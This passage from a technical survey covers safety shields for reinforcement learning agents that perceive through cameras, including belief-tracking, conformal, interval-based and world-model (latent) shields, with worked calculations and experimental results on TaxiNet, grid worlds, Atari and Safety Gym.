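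Calling such a large model at every step took too much computation for learning in a live environment, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. *ShieldVLA* (2026) also uses a vision-language model only in training. The model scores images for safety, and the scores guide the training of a robot policy that later runs without a shield. If the scores were wrong, nothing checks the policy's actions once it is in use.

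*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) measures missed hazards most directly. It tests how well three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters classify 34,912 recorded moments from three robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct answers came mainly from measured distances to people and obstacles. The models received 2 to 32 recent camera images, with or without motion and lidar data, and were not trained for the task.

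Across all 96 combinations of model and input, the models recognized at most 1.06% of the unsafe moments, or about 15 out of 1,419. The best overall accuracy was 73.4%, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a shield. Farooq and colleagues left the distance limits out of the prompt, so the models had no exact boundary between "potentially unsafe" and "unsafe". A shield could also treat both answers as a hazard. But with 32 images and the extra sensor data, the most accurate model correctly labelled only about half of the potentially unsafe moments, and 31% without the extra data. Larger models may do better, although a shield would also need their answers fast enough to act on at every step.

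## Shields that allow for perception errors

A shield can treat a camera reading as evidence about the true state. It then permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the readings, or in a set of states that holds most of the probability. Researchers have built such shields by tracking every possible state, by having the network output a set of states, and by calculating each state's probability from measured error rates. None of these methods needs the fixed error bound ε that the object-detector method uses, but all of them can leave the agent stuck. In tests with error rates from a real aircraft-taxiing network, the shield with the strongest guarantee failed in about a quarter of 20-step runs and got stuck in another fifth.

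### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. After action a, the environment moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), as in any MDP. The agent then receives an observation o with probability Z(o | s′).

With a camera, the observation is the label that the perception network outputs, so Z contains the network's error rates. For example, Z(clear | blocked) is the probability that the network outputs "clear" when the path is blocked. A table of these probabilities accounts for the combined effects of the camera, the lighting and the network, so there is no need to model the images.

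The agent can keep a belief, which gives the probability b(s) of being in each state s, given everything it has observed and done. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / N,

where the sum runs over all states s, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.1 that a stationary obstacle blocks its path. The network reports "clear" for 95% of clear paths and 20% of blocked ones. After one "clear" report, the probability of an obstacle falls to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023. After a second, it falls to about 0.005.

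The second update assumes that errors in successive images are independent. A POMDP can represent correlated errors, such as those from low sun, only if its states also include the lighting conditions.

### Tracking every possible state

Carr and colleagues built a shield that needs no error rates. It tracks only the belief's support, the set of states whose probability is above zero. From support B, action a and observation o lead to the new support

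B′ = {s′ : Z(o | s′) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}.

In other words, the shield keeps every state that the agent could have reached and that could have produced the observation.

The agent must never enter a forbidden state and must reach its goal with probability 1. Whether some policy can satisfy a rule of this type from a given belief depends only on the belief's support, the set of states to which it assigns nonzero probability. The winning region therefore consists of supports instead of single states. The shield permits an action if every support that could result from it is in the winning region.

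Including the goal keeps the agent out of dead ends, where it could no longer reach the goal or the shield would have to block every action. The agent still has to explore enough to reach the goal, and there is no limit on how long this takes.

The model may include extra transitions for the safety part, like any sound abstraction, but for the goal it must include exactly the real transitions, because an extra one could add a route to the goal that does not exist. The model must also list every misreading the network can make. If it omits one, the update may remove the true state from the support when that misreading occurs.

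Such a shield can lead an agent to gather information. In the Evade task, the agent sees only nearby cells but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield blocked two of the agent's possible moves because the other robot might have been close. The agent scanned, which left fewer places where the robot could be.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 states. Carr and colleagues used a logic solver, so they did not have to list them all, and each of their shields took at most a few minutes to compute.

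Ignoring probabilities also makes the shield very cautious. A state with probability 0.0001 restricts the agent as much as one with probability 0.49. If the network occasionally confuses almost any state with any other, an observation rules out very few states, and the shield may block every action.

### Computing the shield in parts

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* reduces the computation by splitting the model. For an 8-by-8 maze, it computes one shield for each quadrant and permits only the actions that all four shields permit. The model for each quadrant also includes the cells just across its border, so the quadrant's shield can block a step into a trap there. A designer can also split a model by subject, for example into one part for fuel and another for collisions.

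The table compares the computing times:

| Task and grid width | States in the full model | One shield | Shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

Splitting doesn't help with the smallest model, but it makes some of the largest ones solvable. The safety proof guarantees that the combined shield never permits a sequence of actions that enters a forbidden state, but not that the separate shields always have a permitted action in common. Corsi and colleagues encountered the same problem when they combined shields for several rules.

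### A network that outputs a set of states

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues uses conformal prediction to replace the network's single estimate with a set of estimates. It does not require a model of the network's errors.

In the standard version, the designer sets aside labelled images that the network has not trained on, called calibration images. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct answer, so worse predictions score higher. With 825 calibration images and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 785th-lowest score, because (825 + 1) × 0.95 = 784.7, which rounds up to 785. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, these are the answers to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.1.

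The set for a new image then contains the correct answer with probability at least 95%, however poor the network is, but a poor network produces larger sets. The proof assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Images drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable.

Scarbro and colleagues first compute an ordinary probabilistic shield with an absolute threshold, as if the agent could see its state. When the network outputs a set of states, the conformal shield permits only the actions that the ordinary shield permits in every state of the set.

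### A robot on a taxiway

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. They took 5,500 camera images with the robot at random positions and used 60% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The network had to identify which of five sideways positions and three headings the robot had, making 15 possible states. The robot could choose to go straight, left or right, with a small chance of moving in a different direction. It failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far.

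They counted how often the network produced each set for each true state in the test images, and a model checker used these counts to calculate the probability of failing or getting stuck within up to 30 steps. They did not drive the robot with the shield. The 825 test images provide only about 55 per state, so the counts are weak evidence of how often rare errors occur.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures less likely, but the robot got stuck more often. When given the true state, the ordinary shield always had at least one permitted action, so perception caused every stuck state. For example, a robot near the left edge may have to turn right, and one near the right edge may have to turn left. If the set contains both positions, no action is safe in both.

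The study compared the conformal shield with one that treated the network's best guess as the true state. At 95% confidence, the robot seldom got stuck with the conformal shield and was more likely to complete its run than with the comparison shield. At the higher confidence levels, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the comparison shield. The study did not model what a stuck robot does next, such as taking another picture.

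### Why the shield invalidates its own calibration

Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove the modest guarantee that, with a chosen probability, each permitted action leaves the agent a way to keep its future risk below the threshold, assuming perfect perception from then on. They could not prove it because a shield changes which states the agent visits.

This is the control-based shift that Scarbro and Mangal describe, and it affects prediction sets too. Suppose the sets contain the true state for 99% of images near the centre line and 75% of images near an edge. The average is then 95% if one image in six comes from near an edge, but 87% if half do.

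The shield needs a calibrated network before it can run, so the first calibration images come from an unshielded agent that acts at random. The guarantee would be straightforward if these images came from the shielded agent's own runs. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded agent to collect new images, recalibrating the network with them, and repeating. Each round changes the shield and therefore the states the agent visits, and they leave open whether the process leads to a guarantee.

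The same problem arises in robot control when a robot's policy changes how nearby people or vehicles move. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds a margin to the safety distance for each policy update. If a distance of 2 metres was valid for the old policy, and the update can increase the prediction error by at most 0.3 metres, the new distance is 2.3 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset. Both methods need a known limit on how much a policy change affects the errors.

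Another approach is to weight the calibration data. If the new policy visits the edge three times as often as the old one, each edge image counts three times as much. This requires the ratio of each data point's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that this ratio is hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces.

### Measuring a real network's errors

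A shield can avoid this problem by using a separate error rate for each state, because changing the policy alone does not change those rates.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured such rates for TaxiNet, the perception network of an experimental Boeing taxiing system. They used 11,108 labelled images. The network identified the sideways position correctly in 62% of them and the heading in 70%. The table shows how it read each position:

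| True position | Images | Read as far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 36% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.4% | 37% | 63% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0% | 1% | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| Right | 3,304 | 0% | 0.1% | 34% | 66% | 0.2% |
| Far right | 629 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 40% | 36% |

The network is least accurate where errors matter most. It classified aircraft at the far left as centred more often than as far left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that its training data mostly showed aircraft following the centre line.

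They also tried a check for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany errors. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it aborts. About 82% of the images passed. On those images, accuracy rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading. The calculated probability of leaving the taxiway also fell.

### What a limited number of images can show

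Measured frequencies are only estimates. The network never classified a far-left position as right of the centre line, but 398 images aren't enough to prove that it never will. Scarbro and Mangal therefore replace each error rate with a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. Robust shielding uses the same method for transition probabilities, but here those are known, and the intervals describe the network's errors.

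With 15 states and 15 possible readings, there are 225 intervals. As in robust shielding, they share one error budget, so for an overall confidence of 95%, each may be wrong with probability 0.05/225 ≈ 0.00022. If a particular misreading never occurs in n images of a state, the upper limit of its interval is

1 − (0.00022/2)^(1/n).

For 100 images, the limit is about 8.7%, so the shield has to allow for such an error in about one of every twelve images even if the network made none in 100 attempts. For 1,000 images, the limit is 0.9%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 9,100 images of each state, or more than 136,000 in all.

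Scarbro and Mangal used a level of 0.05 in their experiments but do not specify whether that was the total for all the intervals or the level for each one. If each of 225 intervals had its own 5% chance of being wrong, about 11 would be wrong on average, and the overall guarantee would not have 95% confidence.

### From one belief to a set of beliefs

If the error rates are known only as intervals, each combination of rates within those intervals gives a different belief, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs rather than the single belief that exact rates would give.

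Like the conformal shield, this shield starts from an ordinary shield, designed for an agent that can see its state. For a belief b, let φ(a, b) be the total probability that b assigns to states in which the ordinary shield permits action a. The new shield permits a only if φ(a, b) is at least β for every belief b in the set, where β is a threshold such as 0.9.

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states. The agent's belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the state does not change during the step. The network outputs one of two readings, and the intervals for its rates are:

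| True state | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The rates in each row must add up to 1, which narrows the intervals for reading A to 0.7–0.9 in state 1 and 0.2–0.4 in state 2. Now the network outputs reading A. If b is the old belief in state 1, and w₁ and w₂ are the rates of reading A in the two states, the new belief in state 1 is

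b · w₁ / (b · w₁ + (1 − b) · w₂).

This is lowest when b and w₁ are as small as possible and w₂ is as large as possible:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538.

It is highest at the opposite extremes:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871.

If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case score is 0.538. The shield permits the action with β = 0.5 and blocks it with β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate a single belief of 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.727 and permit the action in both cases.

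### Keeping the set simple enough to compute

With more states and steps, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to track. Its shape depends on which end of each interval is the worst case, and the number of combinations of ends grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose the set in a box that stores only the lowest and highest possible probability of each state.

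They calculate each side of the new box by linear programming, a fast method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The belief update is not linear, because it multiplies two unknowns, a state's probability and an error rate, and then divides by a total. They remove the division without approximation by changing variables, and replace each product with four linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. For example, if a probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a rate between 0.7 and 0.9, the inequalities allow the product of 0.5 and 0.8 to be anything from 0.39 to 0.41.

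The box therefore contains every possible belief, along with some impossible ones. This keeps the shield safe but makes it stricter than necessary. To estimate how much stricter, Scarbro and Mangal compared the worst-case scores from the box with those from randomly sampled beliefs. The box's scores were 0.05 to 0.06 lower on average. The samples can miss the worst belief, so the real gap may be smaller.

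### A guarantee that fades with time

The ordinary shield permits an action only if the system stays in a chosen set of safe states with probability at least γ. Scarbro and Mangal prove that if all the error-rate intervals are right, an agent that starts in that set and takes only permitted actions stays in it for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ.

This bound shrinks with every step, like the one for shields with an absolute risk threshold. Even with γ = 1, as in all the tests, a threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, and β = 0.9 guarantees only 12%. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would need β ≈ 0.997, but the shield already got stuck in more than a quarter of the taxiing runs at β = 0.95.

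### Four test problems

Scarbro and Mangal tested shields on four problems:

- **TaxiNet:** following the centre line for 20 steps, with error rates from the measurements of Păsăreanu and colleagues. The model has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 readings.
- **Obstacle:** crossing a grid with traps. Its 50 states produce only three different readings.
- **CartPole:** balancing a pole on a cart, with 82 states and 82 readings.
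- **Refuel:** crossing a grid without crashing or running out of fuel. It has 344 states and 29 readings, none of which directly shows a crash or an empty tank.

They compared their worst-case shield with four others. The first uses only the latest reading, and the second tracks a single belief using the estimated error rates. The third tracks up to 500 sampled beliefs, which is faster than the box but can miss the worst case. The fourth is the shield of Carr and colleagues.

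The same trained agent proposed the actions for every shield, and a random permitted action replaced each blocked one. The table gives the percentage of 200 simulated runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck. The error rates in each run came at random from within the intervals, and each shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures:

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
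|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| All possible states (Carr and colleagues) | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Not feasible |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Worst case over the box | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Not feasible | Not feasible |

In CartPole, the reading almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. TaxiNet's readings are much less reliable. The shield of Carr and colleagues has an empty winning region in TaxiNet and blocked almost every run from the first step. The worst-case shield failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck more often.

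Choosing thresholds to minimize failures leaves out some useful settings. In Refuel, the shield that used only the latest reading completed 97% of runs safely with β = 0.5, never got stuck, and failed in the other 3%. In TaxiNet, the single-belief shield completed 63% of runs at its best setting, compared with 53% for the worst-case shield.

The advantage of the worst-case shield is also uncertain. In further TaxiNet tests with deliberately unfavourable error rates and different interval widths, its lowest failure rate was 27%, compared with 29.5% for the single-belief shield. At those settings, the worst-case shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%. The published tables have no results for an unshielded agent, so they don't show how much any of the shields helped.

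### Beliefs compared with prediction sets

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal shield, using images from the simulated taxiway. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, so it completed only 2%. At its most permissive setting, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. Their single-belief shield failed in 47% and completed 38%, and their worst-case shield failed in 32% and completed 22%.

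The conformal shield processes each image separately and treats all the states in a set alike. The belief-based shields also use earlier readings and the relative probabilities of the states, which explains why they had a better balance between failing and getting stuck. The exact differences are less certain, because the error margins for the belief-based shields are consistent with about 100 runs each, not the stated 200. The comparison also assumed constant conditions, so it did not test the conformal shield's calibration problem.

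### Small models and known dynamics

For TaxiNet, the average decision took 0.0094 milliseconds with a single belief, 21 with sampled beliefs and 83 with the worst-case box, so a robot that takes ten images a second could use any of the three. But the worst-case box was already impractical for CartPole, which has 82 states. Sampled beliefs were feasible in all four problems, taking 384 milliseconds per decision in Refuel, but they don't have the safety guarantee.

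The guarantee also applies only to the finite model. CartPole's model divides each of its four continuous variables into three ranges, and a guarantee for the real cart would have to account for the lost detail. The method requires exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles unknown ones, but for an agent that can see its state.

All the tests sampled each misreading independently from the error rates, so none included a camera that repeats the same error over many images in a row. The worst-case shield lets the rates vary within their intervals from step to step, but this does not cover cases where the same error happens every time.

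### Bright and dark taxiways

Confidence intervals account for having too few images, but not for having images taken in conditions that differ from those the system will face. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network read the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

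They then calculated how likely an unshielded aircraft was to stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps, assuming a probability of at least 0.9 that it started centred and straight. The worst-case probability was 0.03 in bright light throughout and 0.55 in the dark. Pooling the images gave 0.31, which is far from the value for either condition.

Intervals computed from pooled images have the same problem. In Watson and colleagues' published counts, the network misread the heading of a centred, straight aircraft in one particular way in 44 of 1,056 bright images (about 4%) and 621 of 1,147 dark ones (about 54%). The pooled rate is 30%, and its interval with the shared error budget runs from roughly 27% to 34%, which excludes both true rates. Collecting more images in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 30%.

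A designer can compute separate intervals for bright and dark conditions, as Watson and colleagues did with error rates. This requires listing all the conditions that matter, collecting images of each, and building a shield that can detect which one applies.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts with a fixed policy and calculates how far the observation probabilities can drift before the policy's performance falls below a required level. The designer can use this figure to decide how much change to tolerate, but still has to measure how much the probabilities have changed once the policy is in use.

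## Checking imagined futures in a learned world model

The shields in the previous section need a finite model of the environment and either calibration images or a table of perception errors. A world model, a neural network trained on recorded images and actions to predict what happens next, can replace all of these. Before each action, the shield runs the world model forward many times and counts how many imagined futures break the safety rule. In most tests, this reduced violations even when the agent saw only images. But the model learns to recognize violations from ones that really happened, and the guarantees hold only if its predictions are very accurate.

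### The parts of the world model

He, León and Belardinelli (2021) introduced this method in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* and called it latent shielding. The shield works on the latent state, the vector of numbers the world model uses to summarise its observations. Their world model comes from Dreamer, an agent design that trains its policy on imagined experience. Its latent state consists of a memory h, which carries information from step to step, and a summary z of the current moment.

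| Part | Input | Output | Closest counterpart in a classical shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | Last latent state and action | New memory h | Memory of the automata |
| Encoder | New image and h | Summary z | Labelling function |
| Transition model | h only | Prediction of z without the image | Abstraction |
| Violation predictor | h and z | "Safe" or "unsafe" | Error state of the safety automaton |

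The encoder and the transition model both output probability distributions over z. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When the two are close, the model can continue without images by taking an action, updating h, drawing a z from the transition model and repeating. Training two more networks to reconstruct the image and predict the reward helps keep information about both in the latent state.

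The violation predictor, which He and colleagues added, learns from recorded steps that the environment has labelled as safe or unsafe. Designers don't have to define hazards in terms of pixels or list the possible transitions. But nobody checks that the learned model allows everything the real environment can do, which is the condition that made a hand-written abstraction sound.

### Latent shielding, step by step

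During a run, the shield works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state, and the agent proposes an action.
2. The shield imagines N futures of H steps each. Every future begins with the proposed action and continues with actions from the agent's own policy, to which the designer can add a little random noise.
3. The violation predictor checks each imagined state. A future counts as unsafe if it contains at least one predicted violation.
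4. If the share of unsafe futures exceeds a threshold, the shield tries the other actions until it finds one that passes. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

In the grid-world experiments, N was 20 and H was 2. The threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.125 during training, so the shield intervened when at least 11 of the 20 futures were unsafe at the start of training, and when at least 3 were unsafe by the end.

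The look-ahead shield for Atari games used the game's own program to search for a safe continuation. Latent shielding samples only futures that the agent is likely to choose, which takes less computation and allows a longer look-ahead. A probabilistic shield calculates an action's risk as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Latent shielding instead assumes that the agent will carry on as usual, so it may block a harmless action because the agent would probably do something dangerous next.

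The agent receives a negative reward instead of the normal one whenever a violation happens or the shield intervenes. Over time, this makes the agent propose fewer unsafe actions.

### Waiting until the model is usable

At the start of training, the violation predictor's outputs are arbitrary. If it marks every state as unsafe, the shield rejects every action the agent proposes. The agent then can't explore properly, and the predictor may never receive the examples that would correct it.

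He and colleagues therefore used a shield introduction schedule, which keeps the shield off until the predictor's error stops falling quickly. In the grid worlds, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until episode 20, on in every second until episode 30, and always on after that. Over the first 100 episodes on a fixed grid, agents with the schedule consistently earned more reward than agents whose shield was on from the start.

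The schedule has an obvious cost, because the agent has no protection while it knows least. A classical shield works from the first step.

### The image grid worlds

The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of a grid and had to reach black targets without entering red squares. It received a reward of 100 for each target and a penalty of 40 for each red square, and each episode lasted 500 steps. One version used a fixed grid, and the other used grids generated by a program. The table gives averages over five trained agents. The last column gives results for the Atari-style shield, which could look ahead by running the real environment.

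| Grid and measure | No shield | Latent shield | Look-ahead in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fixed: violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Fixed: test reward | 13,148 | 15,067 | 12,468 |
| Generated: violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Generated: violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Generated: test reward | 6,825 | 8,084 | 1,938 |

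Latent shielding reduced test violations by a factor of about 7.5 on both kinds of grid, and the agents also earned more reward. But on generated grids, training violations fell by only 8%, a small difference compared with the variation between agents (the standard deviation was 4,686 without a shield and 1,852 with one).

In a second task, a car had to stop as close as possible to a cliff edge, and the agent received the car's distance and speed as numbers instead of images. When the controls repeated the previous action half the time, the shield cut test violations from 0.54 to 0.18 per episode and training violations from 158 to 92. When they repeated it only a tenth of the time, no Dreamer agent drove off the cliff in tests, and the shielded agent received less reward than the unshielded one.

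### Learning danger from violations

The test results are for a finished model, which had learned from thousands of violations by the agents (about 14,000 on generated grids). The model can learn a fixed grid from fewer examples because the red squares are always in the same places. On generated grids, it has to recognise a red square wherever it appears, which probably explains why the shield took so long to become useful.

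According to He and colleagues, these violations are a necessary sacrifice unless the designer can train the model beforehand. A simulator is the natural place to do that, because a physical robot that had to learn about stairs by repeatedly falling down them would soon break.

The environment must also label each violation during training. This is less than a classical shield requires, because the label only has to record a violation that has already happened. A contact switch on a robot's bumper can detect a collision, which is much easier than predicting one from an image. After training, the violation predictor replaces these labels, and the shield can work from images alone. But if the training labels miss some violations, the predictor learns to miss them too.

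A shield that works well also means the world model sees fewer new examples of unsafe states. He et al. gave the world models of three agents the same starting image and the same ten actions, then compared the images they predicted. The latent-shielded agent's model looked the most accurate. The agent with the simulator shield had never entered a red square, and they suggest that its model therefore had difficulty representing one.

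### Looking further ahead with safety critics

A two-step look-ahead misses many dangers, but errors accumulate in longer imagined futures because each step starts from the previous prediction. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, addressed this with safety critics, networks that estimate the cost the agent will incur from a given latent state onwards. Every violation has a fixed cost C.

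One example is a conveyor belt that carries a robot into a vat of acid. With a look-ahead of two steps, the robot can't tell that stepping onto the belt is fatal. A critic can learn from experience that the belt's squares have a high cost, without simulating the whole ride.

The shield simulates 15 steps and adds the critic's estimate of the discounted cost from the last step onward, which is meant to extend the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. A future counts as unsafe if its total discounted cost is at least γ²⁹C, where γ is the discount factor and C is the cost of a violation. This threshold is the least that one violation within 30 steps would add to the total. With γ = 0.999, it is about 0.97C.

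This test detects certain danger much better than probable danger. The critic estimates an average, so if half of all continuations from the last imagined state soon end in a violation, its estimate is only about 0.5C and the future counts as safe. Theorems about sampled futures do not cover this shortcut.

Like RECREG, the method has a learned backup policy that acts when the shield rejects the agent's action. It needed no introduction schedule. The comparison was with DreamerV2, a later version of Dreamer, without a shield:

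| Game | Best score, without / with shield | Violations in training, without / with shield |
|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 34,753 / 57,504 | 11,726 / 8,579 |
| *Seaquest* | 11,400 / 7,040 | 15,697 / 4,889 |

In *Assault*, the player must avoid enemy lasers and keep its gun from overheating. In *Seaquest*, the submarine must not be hit, run out of oxygen or surface too early. The shield reduced violations in both games, but the best *Seaquest* score fell by more than a third. Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent only once, so chance may explain part of these differences, and they call the results preliminary.

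Later that year, Goodall and Belardinelli turned the method into a general framework called AMBS and switched to DreamerV3 (*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). On a small set of Atari games, AMBS led to significantly fewer safety violations during training than other safety-aware methods, and in some games the agent also earned much more reward.

### From games to simulated vehicles

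In the Atari games, avoiding violations often helps the player score, but in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the quickest route to a goal may lead through a hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, tested AMBS on three of these tasks. The agent saw images from the vehicle's camera and controlled its motors with continuous values. It received one point for each goal it reached.

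AMBS alone produced very uneven results. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the two policies worked against each other, with the task policy repeatedly directing the vehicle through a hazard and the backup policy repeatedly braking, so that the vehicle never took the safe way round. They therefore added a penalty for expected violations to the task policy's training. The next table compares AMBS plus the simplest version of this penalty with an unshielded DreamerV3 agent that used a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty while violations exceed a limit.

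| Task | Training frames | Reward, AMBS / Lagrangian | Violations, AMBS / Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 17.3 / 19.2 | 9,354 / 24,996 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 10.6 / 15.8 | 29,720 / 52,157 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 8.9 / 11.2 | 11,423 / 28,639 |

PointGoal2 has more obstacles than PointGoal1, and CarGoal1 has a vehicle that is harder to steer. The shielded agents committed 43% to 63% fewer violations but earned less reward in all three tasks.

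Goodall and Belardinelli also trained agents on PointGoal1 for 10 million frames. With the simple penalty, the agent's behaviour became unstable. Two other, more elaborate penalties, one of them adapted from the probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues, kept it stable and brought the reward close to that of the Lagrangian agent. The shielded agents had about 17,000 to 19,000 violations by the end, compared with about 46,000 for the Lagrangian agent. Shielded agents had already reached 9,000 to 14,000 after the first million frames, so roughly half or more of their violations came in the first tenth of training.

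### RECREG with images

In 2026, Goodall and Belardinelli combined the world model with RECREG. The version of RECREG for small environments tracks the safety rule with an automaton. In the image version, each imagined future continues with the backup policy after the proposed action, whereas in AMBS it continues with the task policy.

Suppose a submarine is heading for a shark that is still 20 steps away. Under the task policy, many imagined futures end in a collision, so AMBS intervenes now. RECREG permits the action as long as the backup policy could still steer the submarine away afterwards. This should give the task policy more freedom if the backup policy is good and the model predicts its effects correctly.

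RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on the past. In one of its two *Seaquest* tests, the submarine had to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single image doesn't show how long ago the pickup happened. During training, the program runs the automaton on true labels from the game and records when it enters its error state. The world model learns to predict this event, so its memory h has to track the time since the pickup. The shield never uses the automaton directly.

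The other rule was that the submarine must not be hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a diver. The table gives the average reward and violation rate over five runs, with rates in ten-thousandths. PPO and CPO do not use a world model.

| Agent | First rule (hits, oxygen, divers): reward / violation rate | 30-step rule: reward / violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no shield | 2,440 / 5.3 | 2,440 / 17.9 |
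| DreamerV3, Lagrangian | 706 / 9.8 | 580 / 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 / 4.2 | 2,480 / 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 / 4.4 | 2,700 / 2.5 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 506 / 25.6 | 80 / 16.8 |
| CPO | 543 / 23.9 | 342 / 22.0 |

RECREG earned the highest average reward under both rules, but its lead over AMBS is uncertain. Under the first rule, the gap is 790 points and each average has a standard error of more than 300. AMBS had slightly fewer violations. Shielding helped most clearly under the 30-step rule, where both shields cut the violation rate by a factor of at least seven without lowering the reward. The first rule mostly describes good play, so even the unshielded agent seldom broke it.

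In Safety Gym, RECREG's violation rates were 9 to 23 times lower than those of unshielded DreamerV3. Its rewards were also lower, by 22% in PointGoal1 and about 60% in the two harder tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli describe RECREG and AMBS as almost inseparable there. If the published rates are per step, RECREG still had about 4 to 21 violations per 1,000-step episode. Each shield roughly doubled training time.

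### How many futures are enough

All these shields estimate a probability from a sample. Suppose the shield should permit an action only if its violation risk under the model is below 1%, and should wrongly permit a riskier action at most once in 100 checks. If the risk is 1% or more, the probability that m independent futures are all safe is at most 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 0.01 at m = 459. The shield can therefore sample 459 futures and permit the action only if none contains a violation. A limit of 0.1% requires 4,603 futures, and each further tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many.

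The published theorems use Hoeffding's inequality, which also applies when some futures are unsafe. It guarantees that the estimated risk is within ε of the model's true figure, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For learned models, the theorems allow only half of ε for sampling error and leave the other half for model error. This quadruples the required number of samples to 2 ln(2/δ)/ε².

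The 2024 AMBS experiments used ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. These settings require 328 futures if they come from the true dynamics and 1,309 if they come from a learned model. The shield sampled 512. RECREG's published settings of ε = δ = 0.01 require about 106,000 futures, but its shield also sampled 512. With a threshold of 0.01, the RECREG shield permits an action if at most five of the 512 futures are unsafe, so an action with a 2.5% risk would pass about once in 100 checks.

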